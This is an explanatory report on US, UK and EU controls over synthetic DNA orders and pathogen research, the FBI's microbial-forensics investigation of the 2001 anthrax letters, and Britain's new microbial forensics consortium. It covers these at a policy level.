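Synthetic DNA, like advanced chips, usually comes from companies that can refuse to sell it. The United States, Britain and the EU want these companies to check each order for dangerous genetic material and each customer for a legitimate purpose, a practice called gene synthesis screening. Other rules govern laboratories that keep or alter dangerous pathogens. In the United States, most of these controls are conditions of federal research funding, so many of them do not apply to laboratories that take no federal money.

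### How a laboratory orders DNA

A researcher who needs a gene can upload its sequence to a supplier's website and receive the DNA by post. The sequence is a string of letters, often a thousand or more, each standing for one nucleotide (the chemical unit of DNA). Some laboratories own a benchtop synthesiser, which makes DNA on site.

Almost all gene synthesis and pathogen research is harmless. But in 2017 two Canadian scientists used commercially ordered DNA to recreate horsepox, an extinct virus, for about $100,000, according to CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*. They hoped to improve vaccines and cancer treatments, but horsepox is a close relative of smallpox, and the study alarmed people who had assumed that an eradicated virus was gone for good.

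When an order arrives, the supplier's software compares it with databases of known organisms. If the closest match is a dangerous one, it flags the order as containing a "sequence of concern". American suppliers have mainly used official lists to decide which organisms count as dangerous. CSIS counts 63 pathogens and toxins on the main federal list, and about 150 items when export-controlled ones are included.

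A list is easy to apply consistently, but it cannot include an organism that nobody has made yet. CSIS worries that AI design tools will eventually produce one, though it considered this well beyond the systems available in 2025. Guidance from the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS, 2023) recommended expanding screening to every sequence known to contribute to disease or toxicity. To do that, suppliers need to know what each gene does, which biologists have not established for many genes.

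The supplier also checks the customer. Under the 2024 American rules, it had to establish each customer's identity, including name, institution and address, for every order, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025). It had to verify that the customer had a legitimate use only if the software flagged the order. A university virologist with a long record of work on the agent would pass easily, but a new company with no laboratory address should not.

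Someone at the supplier then decides whether to fill a flagged order, ask for more information, refuse it or report it to the authorities. Nearly all flagged orders are innocent. If a supplier received 100,000 orders a year and the software flagged 1% of them, its staff would have 1,000 to review, perhaps none of them malicious. At two hours each, the reviews would take 2,000 hours, roughly one full-time job for a specialist. A large company can pay for that, but a small one competing on price has a reason to review quickly or not to screen at all.

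The biggest suppliers began screening orders before any government asked them to. In 2009 they formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium and agreed on a common procedure for screening, record keeping and reporting, according to The Scientist's *Biotechs Bolster Biosecurity to Safeguard the Future of Nucleic Acid Sequencing*. The American government issued its first guidance, which was voluntary, a year later.

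### Testing the screeners

In a trial that became public in 2024, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, including the biologist Kevin Esvelt, ordered genetic material from 38 suppliers. The material came from the 1918 influenza virus, which killed tens of millions of people. The FBI had approved the trial, and the researchers disguised their orders. Thirty-six suppliers sent material, but nobody made a live virus.

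The result is a little less damning than it sounds, because the buyer was a real research organisation and the suppliers could lawfully sell to it. A supplier may have recognised the order and judged the customer acceptable. But it is hard to believe that 36 companies all did, and the test shows that a disguised order could get through almost anywhere.

A Microsoft-led study, published by Wittmann, Horvitz and colleagues in *Science* in October 2025, tested only the screening software. The researchers used AI to redesign 72 toxins and viral proteins on a computer, producing more than 70,000 variants with altered sequences that might still work like the originals. Four screening tools performed unevenly on these variants, and some missed a large share. The researchers told the developers confidentially and worked with them for several months on a fix. Afterwards, the tools caught on average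 about 97% of the variants most likely to work. The researchers released the most sensitive details only to people who passed a vetting process.

Nobody made these proteins either, so "most likely to work" was a computer's estimate, and the missed 3% may include few functioning toxins or many. *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Horvitz, 2026) reports a later test of four repaired tools on much shorter pieces of redesigned sequences. Two tools reliably recognised pieces of only 50 nucleotides, which exceeded what American rules then required, and upgraded versions of the other two improved. The paper still calls for new approaches to screening, because AI design tools are improving as well.

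Testing has therefore improved the screening software. It is less clear that it has improved suppliers' practices, since a company may not run the software or may ignore its warnings. Sentinel Bio, which funds work on biosecurity, wants 90% of suppliers to identify sequences of concern in realistic tests by 2030 (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*). In the MIT trial, about 5% of suppliers declined the order. Identifying a sequence and declining an order are slightly different measures, but the gap between the two figures is very large.

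Sentinel Bio wants to keep would-be attackers uncertain about which suppliers might let an order through. That is sensible, but it means the public cannot see the full results of tests on suppliers and has to trust whoever runs them.

### Who checks the suppliers

American policy has changed repeatedly. In April 2024 the Biden administration made the voluntary guidance a condition of federal research funding, but largely left suppliers to attest to their own compliance. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace that framework. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026) describes how this left the future of screening uncertain. The replacement came out on 5 November 2026, fifteen months after the order's deadline, and takes full effect in October 2027.

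Under the new policy, anyone who receives federal life sciences funding must buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and benchtop synthesis machines, from approved suppliers. To be approved, a supplier must put every order of 50 or more nucleotides through NIST-verified screening, check its customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. Benchtop machines may run only jobs that a verified screener has authorised, except for limited offline use under conditions that NIST has checked.

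NIST will write the standards, maintain the list of sequences of concern, and test screeners and suppliers with trial orders, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* HHS, with the Department of Agriculture, will keep the public list of approved suppliers, as CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* explains. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its funding immediately and stay ineligible for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution.

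This is an improvement on self-attestation if NIST can do the work. The government has given the agency about eleven months but no funding to match the task. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) reports that Drew Endy of Stanford called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress but doubted that the funds would arrive. The policy itself makes NIST's duties subject to available funding. CAISI, another part of NIST, is also short of money.

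Britain published screening guidance for suppliers and users in October 2024. No official checks whether they follow it, though the government has surveyed how widely they do. In July 2026 the government promised to decide within twelve months whether to make the guidance statutory, according to its *UK Biological Security Strategy* (2026). Later that month, Burnham broke up the department responsible for that decision.

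The European Commission included mandatory screening in its proposed Biotech Act in December 2025. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI 2026) cites the proposal as a sign of international progress. The screening requirement would apply to companies selling in the EU, whoever their customers are, which is its main advantage over the American policy. Authorities in each member state would enforce it, but some states have few specialists in this field, so a supplier could be inspected thoroughly in one country and only have to fill in a form in another.

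| | Who must comply | Who checks | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US framework of 2024 | Buyers with federal funding | Mostly the suppliers themselves | Replaced |
| US policy of November 2026 | Buyers with federal funding, and suppliers that want to sell to them | NIST tests screeners and suppliers; HHS and Agriculture list approved suppliers | In force by stages until October 2027 |
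| UK guidance | Nobody is obliged to | Nobody; the government has surveyed uptake | Decision on a law due by July 2027 |
| EU Biotech Act | Suppliers selling in the EU | National authorities | Proposal |

The American policy can still influence suppliers elsewhere. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) argues that foreign companies may adopt American standards without a treaty, to keep access to the market. Companies that sell to universities may also find it cheaper to screen everyone than to run two systems. But a supplier with only private customers has no such incentive, and a person planning an attack is unlikely to pay with federal grant money.

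Two bipartisan bills in Congress, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, would extend screening beyond federally funded buyers. The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants lawmakers to merge them and have the Commerce Department issue binding rules within a year of enactment. In June 2026, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI joined Nobel laureates and leaders of American DNA manufacturers in signing an open letter supporting mandatory screening, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026).

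The manufacturers have a commercial interest in a law, since it would impose on their cheaper rivals a cost they already bear. They may still be right to support one, and the usual objection that an industry cannot afford regulation doesn't apply. But their interest gives Congress a reason to watch who writes the technical standards, and Hopkins lists regulatory capture among the risks.

### The select agent programme

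The United States legally requires laboratories that hold the most dangerous pathogens to have a licence. The federal list covers 63 pathogens and toxins, called select agents, including the organisms that cause anthrax, plague and Ebola. Congress began regulating their transfer in 1996 and extended the rules to possession in 2002, after the anthrax letters. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), part of HHS, runs the programme jointly with the Department of Agriculture.

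An organisation must register before it can hold a select agent, and must renew the registration at least every three years. The FBI checks the background of each person who will have access. Inspectors examine the building, safety procedures, training records and inventory, and they may arrive unannounced. They can suspend a registration, and possessing a select agent without one can lead to prison. The rules apply to private companies as well as universities and government laboratories. A little over 200 organisations are registered, so inspectors can know each of them fairly well. They could not do this if they had to cover every biology laboratory in the country.

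The programme's record is mixed. In 2015 a private company discovered that a supposedly dead anthrax sample from Dugway Proving Ground, an Army site in Utah, was alive. Investigators then found that Dugway had sent live material to nearly 200 laboratories over about a decade. Dugway was registered throughout and inspectors had visited it, but inspecting rooms and paperwork does not reveal that a method for killing spores sometimes fails. Inventories are also less useful for tracking microbes than for tracking chips or uranium, because microbes reproduce.

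The programme covers only the agents on its list, a limitation it shares with DNA screening that relies on lists. The virus that causes COVID-19 is not a select agent, although certain laboratory-made combinations of it with the 2003 SARS virus are. A laboratory can do worrying work on an unlisted organism without ever being inspected by the programme.

### The policy on gain-of-function research

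Gain-of-function research gives an organism new or stronger properties. Much of it, such as altering bacteria to make insulin, is harmless. The controversial experiments are those that could make a pathogen spread more easily, cause worse disease or resist treatment. Supporters say these experiments can warn of pandemics and help with vaccines, while critics say they could start a pandemic.

In July 2026, the Trump administration replaced the earlier rules with the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), which forbids federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research. The ban covers any experiment that could seriously harm society and that is meant to produce, produces or has a substantial risk of producing any of seven outcomes, including greater transmissibility and the revival of an extinct agent. The policy also bans funding for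 life sciences research in countries of concern or with institutions of concern abroad.

The hard cases are experiments that could potentially meet the definition. They go through several steps:

1. The lead researcher decides whether the proposal might qualify and attests to the answer in writing.
2. If it might, a committee of at least five experts at the researcher's institution helps to weigh the risks and benefits. If the funder is interested, they write a full assessment and a plan to reduce the risks.
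3. A single independent review body for the whole government examines these documents, normally within 90 days, and makes a recommendation.
4. The funding agency decides. If it pays for the work, the institution's committee checks at least once a year that the researcher is following the plan.

A researcher who unexpectedly produces something dangerous must stop work and report it within 24 hours. If the researcher fails to recognise and report it, both the researcher and the institution can lose federal life sciences funding for up to five years.

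The policy replaces a system built around a short list of pathogens with one based on what the research could lead to (Cobb, *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, 2026). That closes the gap for unlisted organisms, but people have to agree on what counts as a "substantial risk" or "significant negative societal consequences". Even some scientists who favour tighter rules fear that the vague wording will cause confusion (SEJ, *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*, 2026). Infectious disease experts told Infection Control Today that the restrictions could weaken preparation for outbreaks (*Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy*, 2026). Because the policy carries penalties of up to five years, a cautious university may turn down useful work that it was not meant to stop.

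Oversight relies heavily on the researcher's own initial assessment. The review body may audit up to 25% of the attestations that a project raises no concern. Even if it audited the full 25% and recognised every mistake, it would miss three out of four wrong attestations. If researchers submitted 10,000 such attestations a year, auditing 2,500 would mean about ten audits every working day, each requiring someone who understands the biology.

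The ban doesn't cover most purely computational work, including the design of a new organism, unless an entity of concern is involved. The policy applies once someone proposes to make the organism, and a White House group will monitor AI in biology in the meantime, according to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026). Government tests of AI models for biological misuse address some of the computational work that the ban leaves out.

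### What private money can pay for

A privately funded laboratory in the United States must register to hold a select agent. Its other obligations depend largely on whether its institution also takes federal money.

A university with federal life sciences grants has to evaluate all its life sciences research under the July policy, whoever funds it. It must report potentially dangerous, privately funded projects to its main federal funder every year. The funding ban cannot stop these projects because they have no federal funding to withhold, but the university may not want to annoy an agency that pays for much of its other research.

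A company or institute with no federal money has no duty under the policy. The government "strongly encourages" it to set up equivalent oversight and warns that failing to do so may affect its chances of getting federal money later, but a firm with wealthy investors may never want that money. A footnote in the policy states that stopping all dangerous gain-of-function research would take a new law, and the administration has asked a working group to explore the options.

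A case in Reedley, California, suggests how little officials may know about private laboratories. In December 2022 a local code enforcement officer noticed a garden hose sticking out of a supposedly empty warehouse. Inside was an unlicensed laboratory with about a thousand mice and samples labelled as infectious agents, including HIV and malaria. A congressional committee later criticised the CDC for declining to test the samples. The operation seems to have been a business selling medical test kits, with no sign of a weapons plot, but no federal inspector had known about it.

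### The case for one agency

Biosafety specialists have proposed a single national biosafety and biosecurity agency to take over work now spread across HHS, Agriculture and other departments. It would license and inspect high-risk laboratories, review dangerous experiments and enforce DNA screening, regardless of who funds the research.

The main argument is that the present overseers have a conflict of interest. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), part of HHS, is the largest public funder of biomedical research. If NIH finds that a grantee has done something dangerous, it also exposes its own decision to fund the work. In 2023 the HHS inspector general found that NIH had not effectively monitored grants to EcoHealth Alliance, a nonprofit that passed some of the money to the Wuhan Institute of Virology. NIH had reason to watch this research but failed to follow up on it, and one progress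 report arrived nearly two years late. The audit did not investigate where COVID-19 came from.

The select agent programme has a related problem, because the CDC and the Department of Agriculture run both the programme and some of the laboratories it regulates. To deal with this, each agency inspects the other's laboratories. Congress's auditors noted in 2017 that the programme was still not structurally independent of the laboratories it oversees.

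The July policy only partly addresses this objection. Its review body is meant to be independent, but the funding agencies set it up and make the final decision on each grant. Oversight independent of the department that funds the research would need an act of Congress, according to Reason (2025). Senator Rand Paul's Risky Research Review Act would create a separate board that must approve high-risk projects before agencies can fund them. This would remove the conflict of interest over grants but would not change the oversight of most private research, so it is a much smaller reform than a full agency.

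Opponents object to the cost of a new agency, which would need inspectors, lawyers and scientists who can follow current research. Nobody has produced a budget for it as detailed as the Institute for Progress's plan for CAISSI. Supporters can point out that the government already pays for select agent inspectors and grant reviewers, who could move to the new agency. The agency could also charge fees, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission does to recover most of its budget. Fees work less well in biology, because a university laboratory would probably pay them out of a federal grant, whereas a power company can pass them on to its customers.

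Delay is a stronger objection. Reorganisations distract staff, and experienced inspectors may leave rather than move. Researchers also fear another queue for review, which could do harm when they need to study a new, spreading virus quickly. The July policy allows expedited review in a declared emergency, and a statute could do the same. Congress could also transfer the select agent inspectors as a unit, so that inspections continue while the rest of the agency is set up.

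Whether a new agency would duplicate existing work depends on how Congress wrote the law. If every other office stayed in place, a laboratory might answer to one more inspector asking the same questions. Merging the existing offices into the new agency would reduce the number of inspectors, but HHS and Agriculture would have to give up staff and authority, which departments rarely do willingly. Agriculture could also fairly argue for keeping some of its role, since an expert on human viruses may know little about a disease of cattle.

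In 1974 Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission, which had both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety, and gave the safety role to what became the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. This precedent supports making a biological regulator independent of the agency that funds the research, but the biological regulator would have a harder job. It would have to find places like the warehouse in Reedley, whereas the nuclear regulator oversees a limited number of large, conspicuous plants. To find them, it would need authority over private laboratories and suppliers, which Congress could also give to the existing agencies. If there is only enough money and political attention for one of these reforms, extending the rules to private work would probably reduce the risk more than moving the inspectors to an independent agency.

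## The anthrax letters of 2001: how microbial forensics began

If controls on laboratories fail and someone releases a pathogen, the government has to find out where it came from and who was responsible. The United States faced this task in the autumn of 2001, when letters containing anthrax spores infected 22 people and killed five of them. The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) took about six years to trace the spores to a flask in an Army laboratory and concluded that a scientist who worked there had sent the letters. He died before prosecutors could charge him. An official review later found that the genetic link between the letters and the flask was weaker than the government had claimed.

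### The attack and the FBI's readiness

The first letters were postmarked 18 September, a week after the terrorist attacks on New York and Washington. Investigators recovered two of them, addressed to the *New York Post* and the NBC newsreader Tom Brokaw. They inferred from the pattern of infections that others had gone to ABC, CBS and a publisher in Florida. Letters to Senators Tom Daschle and Patrick Leahy followed on 9 October.

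On 4 October, Florida officials announced that Robert Stevens, a photo editor at the publisher, had inhalational anthrax, the first American case in almost 25 years. He died the next day. The National Research Council's *Review of the Scientific Approaches Used During the FBI's Investigation* (2011) records that eleven people fell ill after inhaling spores, five of whom died, and eleven others had skin infections. Two of the dead worked at a Washington sorting office that had handled the unopened letters to the senators. About 32,000 people started taking antibiotics as a precaution.

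The FBI had set up a Hazardous Material Response Unit in 1996 to investigate biological attacks. *Validation of high throughput sequencing and microbial forensics applications* (Budowle, Connell et al., 2014) nevertheless describes the forensic infrastructure of 2001 as "inadequately prepared", because scientists had yet to develop or validate many of the methods the FBI needed. Randall Murch, a co-author of that paper, gave a more favorable account in *Bioattribution Needs a Coherent International Approach to Improve Global Biosecurity* (2015), crediting the government with reasonably mature investigative capabilities and the necessary laws. The two accounts can both be right, since the FBI had experienced agents and legal powers but little of the laboratory science.

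The government had no list of the laboratories that held anthrax, because the select agent rules did not yet cover possession. The FBI had to compile one from transfer records, published research, interviews, and inventories it subpoenaed from more than 100 high-security laboratories. No one was clearly in charge of the scientific work until 2003, when the FBI created a unit for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear investigations.

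The FBI spent 600,000 working hours on the case, roughly 300 years of full-time work for one person, and had help from 29 outside laboratories. *A machine learning toolkit for genetic engineering attribution to facilitate biosecurity* (Alley, Turpin and colleagues, 2020) puts the cost at $100 million.

### From a strain to a flask

Scientists identified the strain within weeks. *Molecular Subtyping of Bacillus anthracis and the 2001 Bioterrorism-Associated Anthrax Outbreak* (Hoffmaster, Fitzgerald and colleagues, 2002) describes how the CDC compared 135 cultures of bacteria from the outbreak. The CDC counted how many times certain short stretches of DNA repeated, because the number differs between strains. All 135 cultures matched the Ames strain.

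The Ames strain came from a cow that died in Texas in 1981. The Army's infectious disease institute at Fort Detrick, Maryland, received it and later shared it with other laboratories. The strain is rare in nature, so the match immediately narrowed the possible sources to about 20 laboratories. But the match could not show which laboratory the spores came from, since all of them had the strain.

An Army technician found a way to distinguish them. The technician grew spores from the letters for longer than usual and noticed that a small percentage of the colonies had an odd colour, texture or growth pattern. Each colony descends from a single cell, so an odd colony can indicate a mutation in that cell.

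Geneticists then read the DNA of the unusual colonies and compared it with that of ordinary Ames bacteria. They found stretches of DNA that were duplicated or missing. The FBI chose four of these mutations as markers and called the two duplications A1 and A3 and the two deletions D and E.

Sequencing every laboratory's anthrax would have been too expensive, because a satisfactory sequence of a single genome cost about $500,000 at the time. Instead, four contractors developed tests using the polymerase chain reaction, which copies a chosen piece of DNA until there is enough to detect. The tests had to find a few mutants among many ordinary bacteria. In trials, the most sensitive test could detect one mutant in 100,000 cells, according to *Anthrax* (2014), a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress.

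Meanwhile the FBI was collecting anthrax to test. In February 2002 it subpoenaed 16 American laboratories for two samples of every Ames stock they held. It also asked foreign laboratories for samples and searched three American ones. The resulting repository had 1,070 samples, 1,059 of them usable. The contractors screened them between 2004 and 2007, and eight contained all four mutations.

Seven of the eight samples came from Fort Detrick, and the other came from a laboratory that had recently received material. Investigators used submission records to trace all eight to RMR-1029, a flask of spores at Fort Detrick.

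The flask's history explains its unusual mixture of mutants. Microbiologists normally start a culture from a single colony to keep it genetically uniform. But the Army needed a large standard supply of spores for testing vaccines, so in 1997 it pooled 35 production runs, 13 from Dugway Proving Ground and 22 from Fort Detrick, and concentrated the 164 litres of material to about one litre. Dugway had not started its runs from single colonies, and its culture plates regularly showed small outgrowths typical of mutants. Pooling so many batches brought several rare mutants together, and another stock would have to contain the same four mutants to be mistaken for this one.

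### How much the match proves

Forensic scientists can often calculate how rare a human DNA profile is by multiplying the frequencies of its separate markers. The same calculation gives a badly misleading answer for anthrax. The FBI's statistical contractor analysed the 947 samples with clear results for every mutation. Of these, 27 contained A1, 16 contained A3, 51 contained D and 16 contained E. If the mutations occurred independently of one another, the expected number of samples with all four would be:

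947 × (27/947) × (16/947) × (51/947) × (16/947) ≈ 0.0004

The contractor found eight matches. Anthrax bacteria reproduce by copying themselves, and laboratories copy one another's stocks, so mutations present together in one stock tend to turn up together in its descendants. The eight matches may all be copies of one original, in which case they are not independent evidence. Seven came from Fort Detrick, which is less striking given that one laboratory supplied 63% of the samples in the analysis, according to the National Research Council. On average, that laboratory would account for five of any eight samples chosen at random.

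A better method uses the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of a match if the letters' spores came from the flask, divided by the probability of a match if they came from somewhere else. Multiplying the odds before the test that the spores came from the flask by this ratio gives the odds after it.

The numbers in this example are assumed. Suppose that, before the test, investigators put the odds at 1 to 9 that the spores came from the flask rather than from an unrelated stock missing from the repository. The chance of finding all four mutations in the flask is 90% if it is the source, and 1%, by coincidence, if it is not.

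likelihood ratio = 0.90 ÷ 0.01 = 90

odds after the match = 90 × 1/9 = 10 to 1

The flask is now about 91% likely to be the source. But if growing anthrax in bulk often produces these same mutations, so that the chance of a coincidence is 20%, the likelihood ratio falls to 4.5 and the odds fall to 1:2. The flask is then only 33% likely to be the source.

The strength of the match therefore depends on how often the mutations arise independently, which the FBI did not know. In 2007 it convened a panel of scientists, who recommended experiments on how different growing conditions affect the mutations. The FBI considered such studies academic and did not carry them out.

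GAO found part of the answer in the FBI's data. It identified 119 samples from stocks that had had no connection to Fort Detrick since the flask was created. It also examined a 2007 experiment in which the contractors tested 30 repeat samples taken directly from RMR-1029.

| Mutation | Detected in 30 samples from the flask | Detected in 119 unrelated samples |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | 17 | 0 |
| A3 | 29 | 0 |
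| D | 24 | 8 |
| E | 30 | 0 |

Mutation D is poor evidence of a link to the flask, because it was as common in the unrelated samples as in those from laboratories that had received material from Fort Detrick. The other three mutations are much better evidence for the FBI's case because they were absent from all 119 samples, although by the rule of three each could still occur in up to 2.5% of unrelated stocks. Bulk production might also create them more often than ordinary laboratory work does.

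The tests on the flask itself revealed a different weakness. The A1 test missed its mutation in 13 of the 30 samples. If errors in the four tests are independent, the chance that a sample from the flask would test positive for everything is:

0.57 × 0.97 × 0.80 × 1.00 ≈ 0.44

More than half of such samples would fail to match. A laboratory could therefore have held material from RMR-1029, submitted an honest sample and gone undetected. The FBI's contractor had also excluded 112 samples with missing or unclear results, four of which were positive for the other three mutations.

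When GAO allowed for these errors, it found 16 more samples with over a 1% chance of having come from a stock with all four mutations. Fifteen were from the two laboratories that already had matches, so the correction mostly supports the FBI's conclusion. The sixteenth was unrelated to the flask, and three samples from copies of the same stock tested negative for all four mutations.

Some of the errors began with sample collection. The subpoena told laboratories to send a "representative sample" without specifying how many colonies to take. One laboratory submitted three samples, and agents who searched it found 68 more. A scientist told GAO that he had ignored the instructions while an FBI investigator watched. His sample tested negative for all four mutations, although an earlier sample from the same stock had tested positive for all of them. Laboratories also had to send their samples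 to Fort Detrick for preparation, so staff at the institute that held the flask handled the evidence.

Even proof that the spores in the letters descended from those in flask RMR-1029 would not have identified the sender. Someone must have grown them rather than taking them straight from the flask. They were probably grown in two batches, because the spores in the New York letters were less pure than those sent to the senators. The flask held about 30 billion spores per millilitre, so a thief would have needed only a tiny amount to start a culture, and the Army's records of withdrawals could not rule out such a theft.

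Murch separates scientific attribution, which links a sample to its source, from legal attribution, which is a judgement about who committed the crime. The match gave the FBI a short list of people with access to the flask, but the FBI needed other evidence to choose among them.

### A case that never reached court

In August 2002, five years before the genetic work pointed to the flask, Attorney General John Ashcroft publicly named Steven Hatfill, a former Fort Detrick scientist, as a "person of interest". Hatfill sued, and in June 2008 the government agreed to pay him $5.82 million. The Justice Department formally cleared him two months later.

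By then the FBI suspected Bruce Ivins, the Fort Detrick microbiologist who had created and looked after RMR-1029. Ivins died by suicide on 29 July 2008, as the FBI was preparing to charge him. He had maintained his innocence, according to Good Morning America (2011). The Justice Department closed the case in February 2010, concluding that Ivins had acted alone. It also relied on ordinary evidence, including his unusually late hours in the laboratory before the mailings. Because there was no trial, defence lawyers could not challenge any of the evidence in court.

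In 2008, the FBI asked the National Research Council, part of the National Academies, to review the science used in its investigation. The council's committee read more than 9,000 pages of documents. It did not examine the criminal evidence or classified material, and it took no position on whether Ivins was guilty.

In February 2011 the committee reported that science alone could not establish where the spores came from. The genetic results were consistent with the flask as the source but did not prove it. This contradicted the Justice Department, which had written that investigators had "conclusively identified" RMR-1029 as the parent of the spores in the letters. The National Research Council also disagreed with the government about several other points:

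- The Justice Department argued that the sender must have had significant technical skill. The committee found no scientific basis for judging this, and thought the work could have taken anything from two days to several months. According to KUNC's *FBI Faulted for Overstating Science in Anthrax Case* (2011), it also rejected the claim that only Ivins had the specialised knowledge.
- Ivins had submitted a sample labelled as RMR-1029 that did not match. The Justice Department argued that a properly prepared sample could not have missed all four mutations. The committee considered this inference weaker than the department had stated.
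- The FBI had collected samples at an undisclosed overseas site where a terrorist group had allegedly worked on anthrax. Some tests found traces of Ames DNA and others did not, and nobody could grow live anthrax from the samples. The committee learned of this only near the end of its work and called for a review of the classified evidence.

GAO's figures partly support the Justice Department on Ivins's sample. The test for mutation E detected it in all 30 samples from the flask, so the tests would seldom miss every mutation in a sample of similar concentration. But they might miss them all in a more dilute sample. In a separate experiment on other material, the test missed E in two of three repeats after only a tenfold dilution.

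The committee did agree with the FBI that nobody had genetically engineered the anthrax. It also found no sign that anyone had added silicon to help the spores spread through the air. Some people had taken the silicon as evidence of a state weapons programme, but it was inside the spores' coats. The FBI could not fully explain the amount in the *New York Post* letter.

GAO's review, in December 2014, covered only the validation of the genetic tests and the statistics. The tests had generally met the FBI's requirements, but each contractor had followed its own procedure, one had skipped a step, and none had calculated how much confidence the results deserved. The FBI sought formal statistical advice only after it had finished screening the samples, too late to change how it collected them. GAO recommended a standard framework for validating tests, and another for involving statisticians from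 the start of an investigation.

The FBI accepted both recommendations, and GAO now lists them as implemented. GAO closed the statistical one because the FBI had created a post for a senior statistician, which GAO judged to satisfy the recommendation's "spirit". That is a modest response, since a single official can retire or be overruled in a crisis. The FBI never did its own formal study of the lessons of the scientific investigation because it considered the case unique and closed.

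RMR-1029 remains the best-supported source, because three of the mutations are absent from every unrelated sample and the matches that testing probably missed come almost entirely from the same two laboratories. The case against Ivins is harder to assess because it depends heavily on evidence that neither review examined.

### A permanent laboratory for biological evidence

The main institution to come out of the investigation is the Department of Homeland Security's National Bioforensic Analysis Center at Fort Detrick. Castro and De Ungria (2022) date it to 2004 in *Methods used in microbial forensics and epidemiological investigations for stronger health systems*. The National Research Council gives 2008, perhaps because the centre worked in borrowed space before it had its own building. The centre analyses samples for the FBI and can handle pathogens that have no vaccine or treatment.

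The centre also validates tests before an emergency. When a university or a military laboratory develops a new test, it must provide data on the test's accuracy and sensitivity. The centre then runs its own trials, and an outside body accredits the method under an international standard. In 2001 the FBI had to commission tests during the investigation, and developing them all took more than five years.

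A separate laboratory also means the FBI does not have to send evidence to a suspect's workplace. But the centre stores dangerous pathogens too, so its own staff could come under suspicion, and the FBI would then need another qualified laboratory.

The centre is half of a larger biodefence laboratory that cost about $45 million a year in 2017. The Trump administration proposed closing the laboratory that year to save money, but Congress continued to fund it. GAO now describes the forensic centre as the lead federal facility for analysing biological evidence in criminal investigations.

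The larger laboratory would cost $45 million a year, so in a little over two years it would spend as much as the whole anthrax investigation did. That makes it hard to defend as a cheaper way of solving such cases, and the better argument for it is speed. The government took six years to identify the laboratory the spores had probably come from, and in that time a sender with more spores could have attacked again. A president could not wait that long to decide how to respond to an attack that might have come from a foreign state.

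Investigators can now sequence whole genomes quickly and cheaply, which removes one of the main obstacles of 2001. They would no longer have to rely on a technician noticing odd colonies or on four chosen mutations. The National Research Council thought newer sequencing methods might strengthen or weaken the link to RMR-1029 and urged the government to preserve the evidence.

Old samples can still yield new data. *The genome sequence of Bacillus anthracis strain "Bundesheer"* (Mayerhofer-Rochel, Plicka and colleagues, June 2026) describes anthrax bacteria from a postal sack at the American embassy in Vienna in 2001. The strain closely resembles the original Ames strain, but this does not show how the bacteria reached Vienna. Contaminated American mail is an obvious possibility, since the letter to Senator Leahy had passed through a State Department mail annex by mistake.

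Sequencing alone cannot show how often a mutation arises independently. In 2014, GAO considered this the main scientific gap, and research funded by Homeland Security was still years from closing it. Machine learning does not fill the gap either. Alley and colleagues' software could identify the source laboratory of engineered DNA about 70% of the time, but the anthrax in the letters was not engineered.

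Investigators in a future case may also have less to compare their evidence with. The Ames strain had been in laboratories for only 20 years, and about 20 laboratories held it, many of which had records of where they got it. A pathogen that is common in nature could come from thousands of places, and a hostile government would not submit samples of its stocks. The National Research Council therefore called for access to strain collections from around the world. No single laboratory is likely to have these, and Britain has formed a consortium for its own forensic work.

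Criminal courts have established rules about evidence and proof. Murch noted in 2015 that the United States had no comparable framework for deciding when evidence is strong enough to blame an attack on a foreign government or group and act against it.

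## The UK Microbial Forensics Consortium: attribution as a standing service

In July 2023 Britain started building a permanent service for investigating suspicious outbreaks, so that it would not have to set one up during an emergency, as the FBI had to in 2001. The service, called the UK Microbial Forensics Consortium, is a network of existing laboratories that test samples from patients, farm animals, crops, food and fish. The Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), part of the Ministry of Defence, leads it. By July 2026 the network had a shared software tool and draft procedures, but the government did not expect it to start operating until 2027.

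### A network instead of a new centre

The American forensic centre at Fort Detrick usually gets involved once someone suspects a crime, whereas British laboratories are supposed to raise the suspicion themselves. An attack on cattle, for example, might look like ordinary disease for weeks, and a veterinary laboratory would probably see it long before the police did.

The Defence and Security Accelerator, which funds research for the ministry, set out the intended procedure in DASA's *Future-Proofing Biosecurity by Strengthening the UK’s Microbial Forensic Capability* (2024). Suppose a laboratory receives tissue from sick cattle:

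1. Its staff identify the pathogen and read its genome, as they would anyway. The consortium's software checks the same data for anomalies.
2. If the software flags something, such as a gene that does not belong in that organism, specialists decide whether the anomaly is real.
3. The resulting alert can start or support a public health investigation, a criminal investigation, or both.

The network's draft guidance covers alerts, the handling of exhibits and the chain of custody, which is a record of who has held each piece of evidence and what they did with it. Laboratories that test for disease do not normally handle samples to a criminal court's standard. By the time an alert comes, a technician may have used half the sample and thrown away the packaging. Staff then need to seal what is left, keep part of it untouched and log every transfer. Otherwise a defence lawyer or a foreign government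 can argue that somebody contaminated or swapped the sample.

Dstl coordinates the work, and a group of bioinformaticians (specialists in analysing genetic data by computer) develops the tools. According to the UK Government's *UK Microbial Forensics Consortium*, a 16-member advisory board drawn from each sector and all four UK nations oversees standards. More groups are to define the rules for sampling, forensics and quality.

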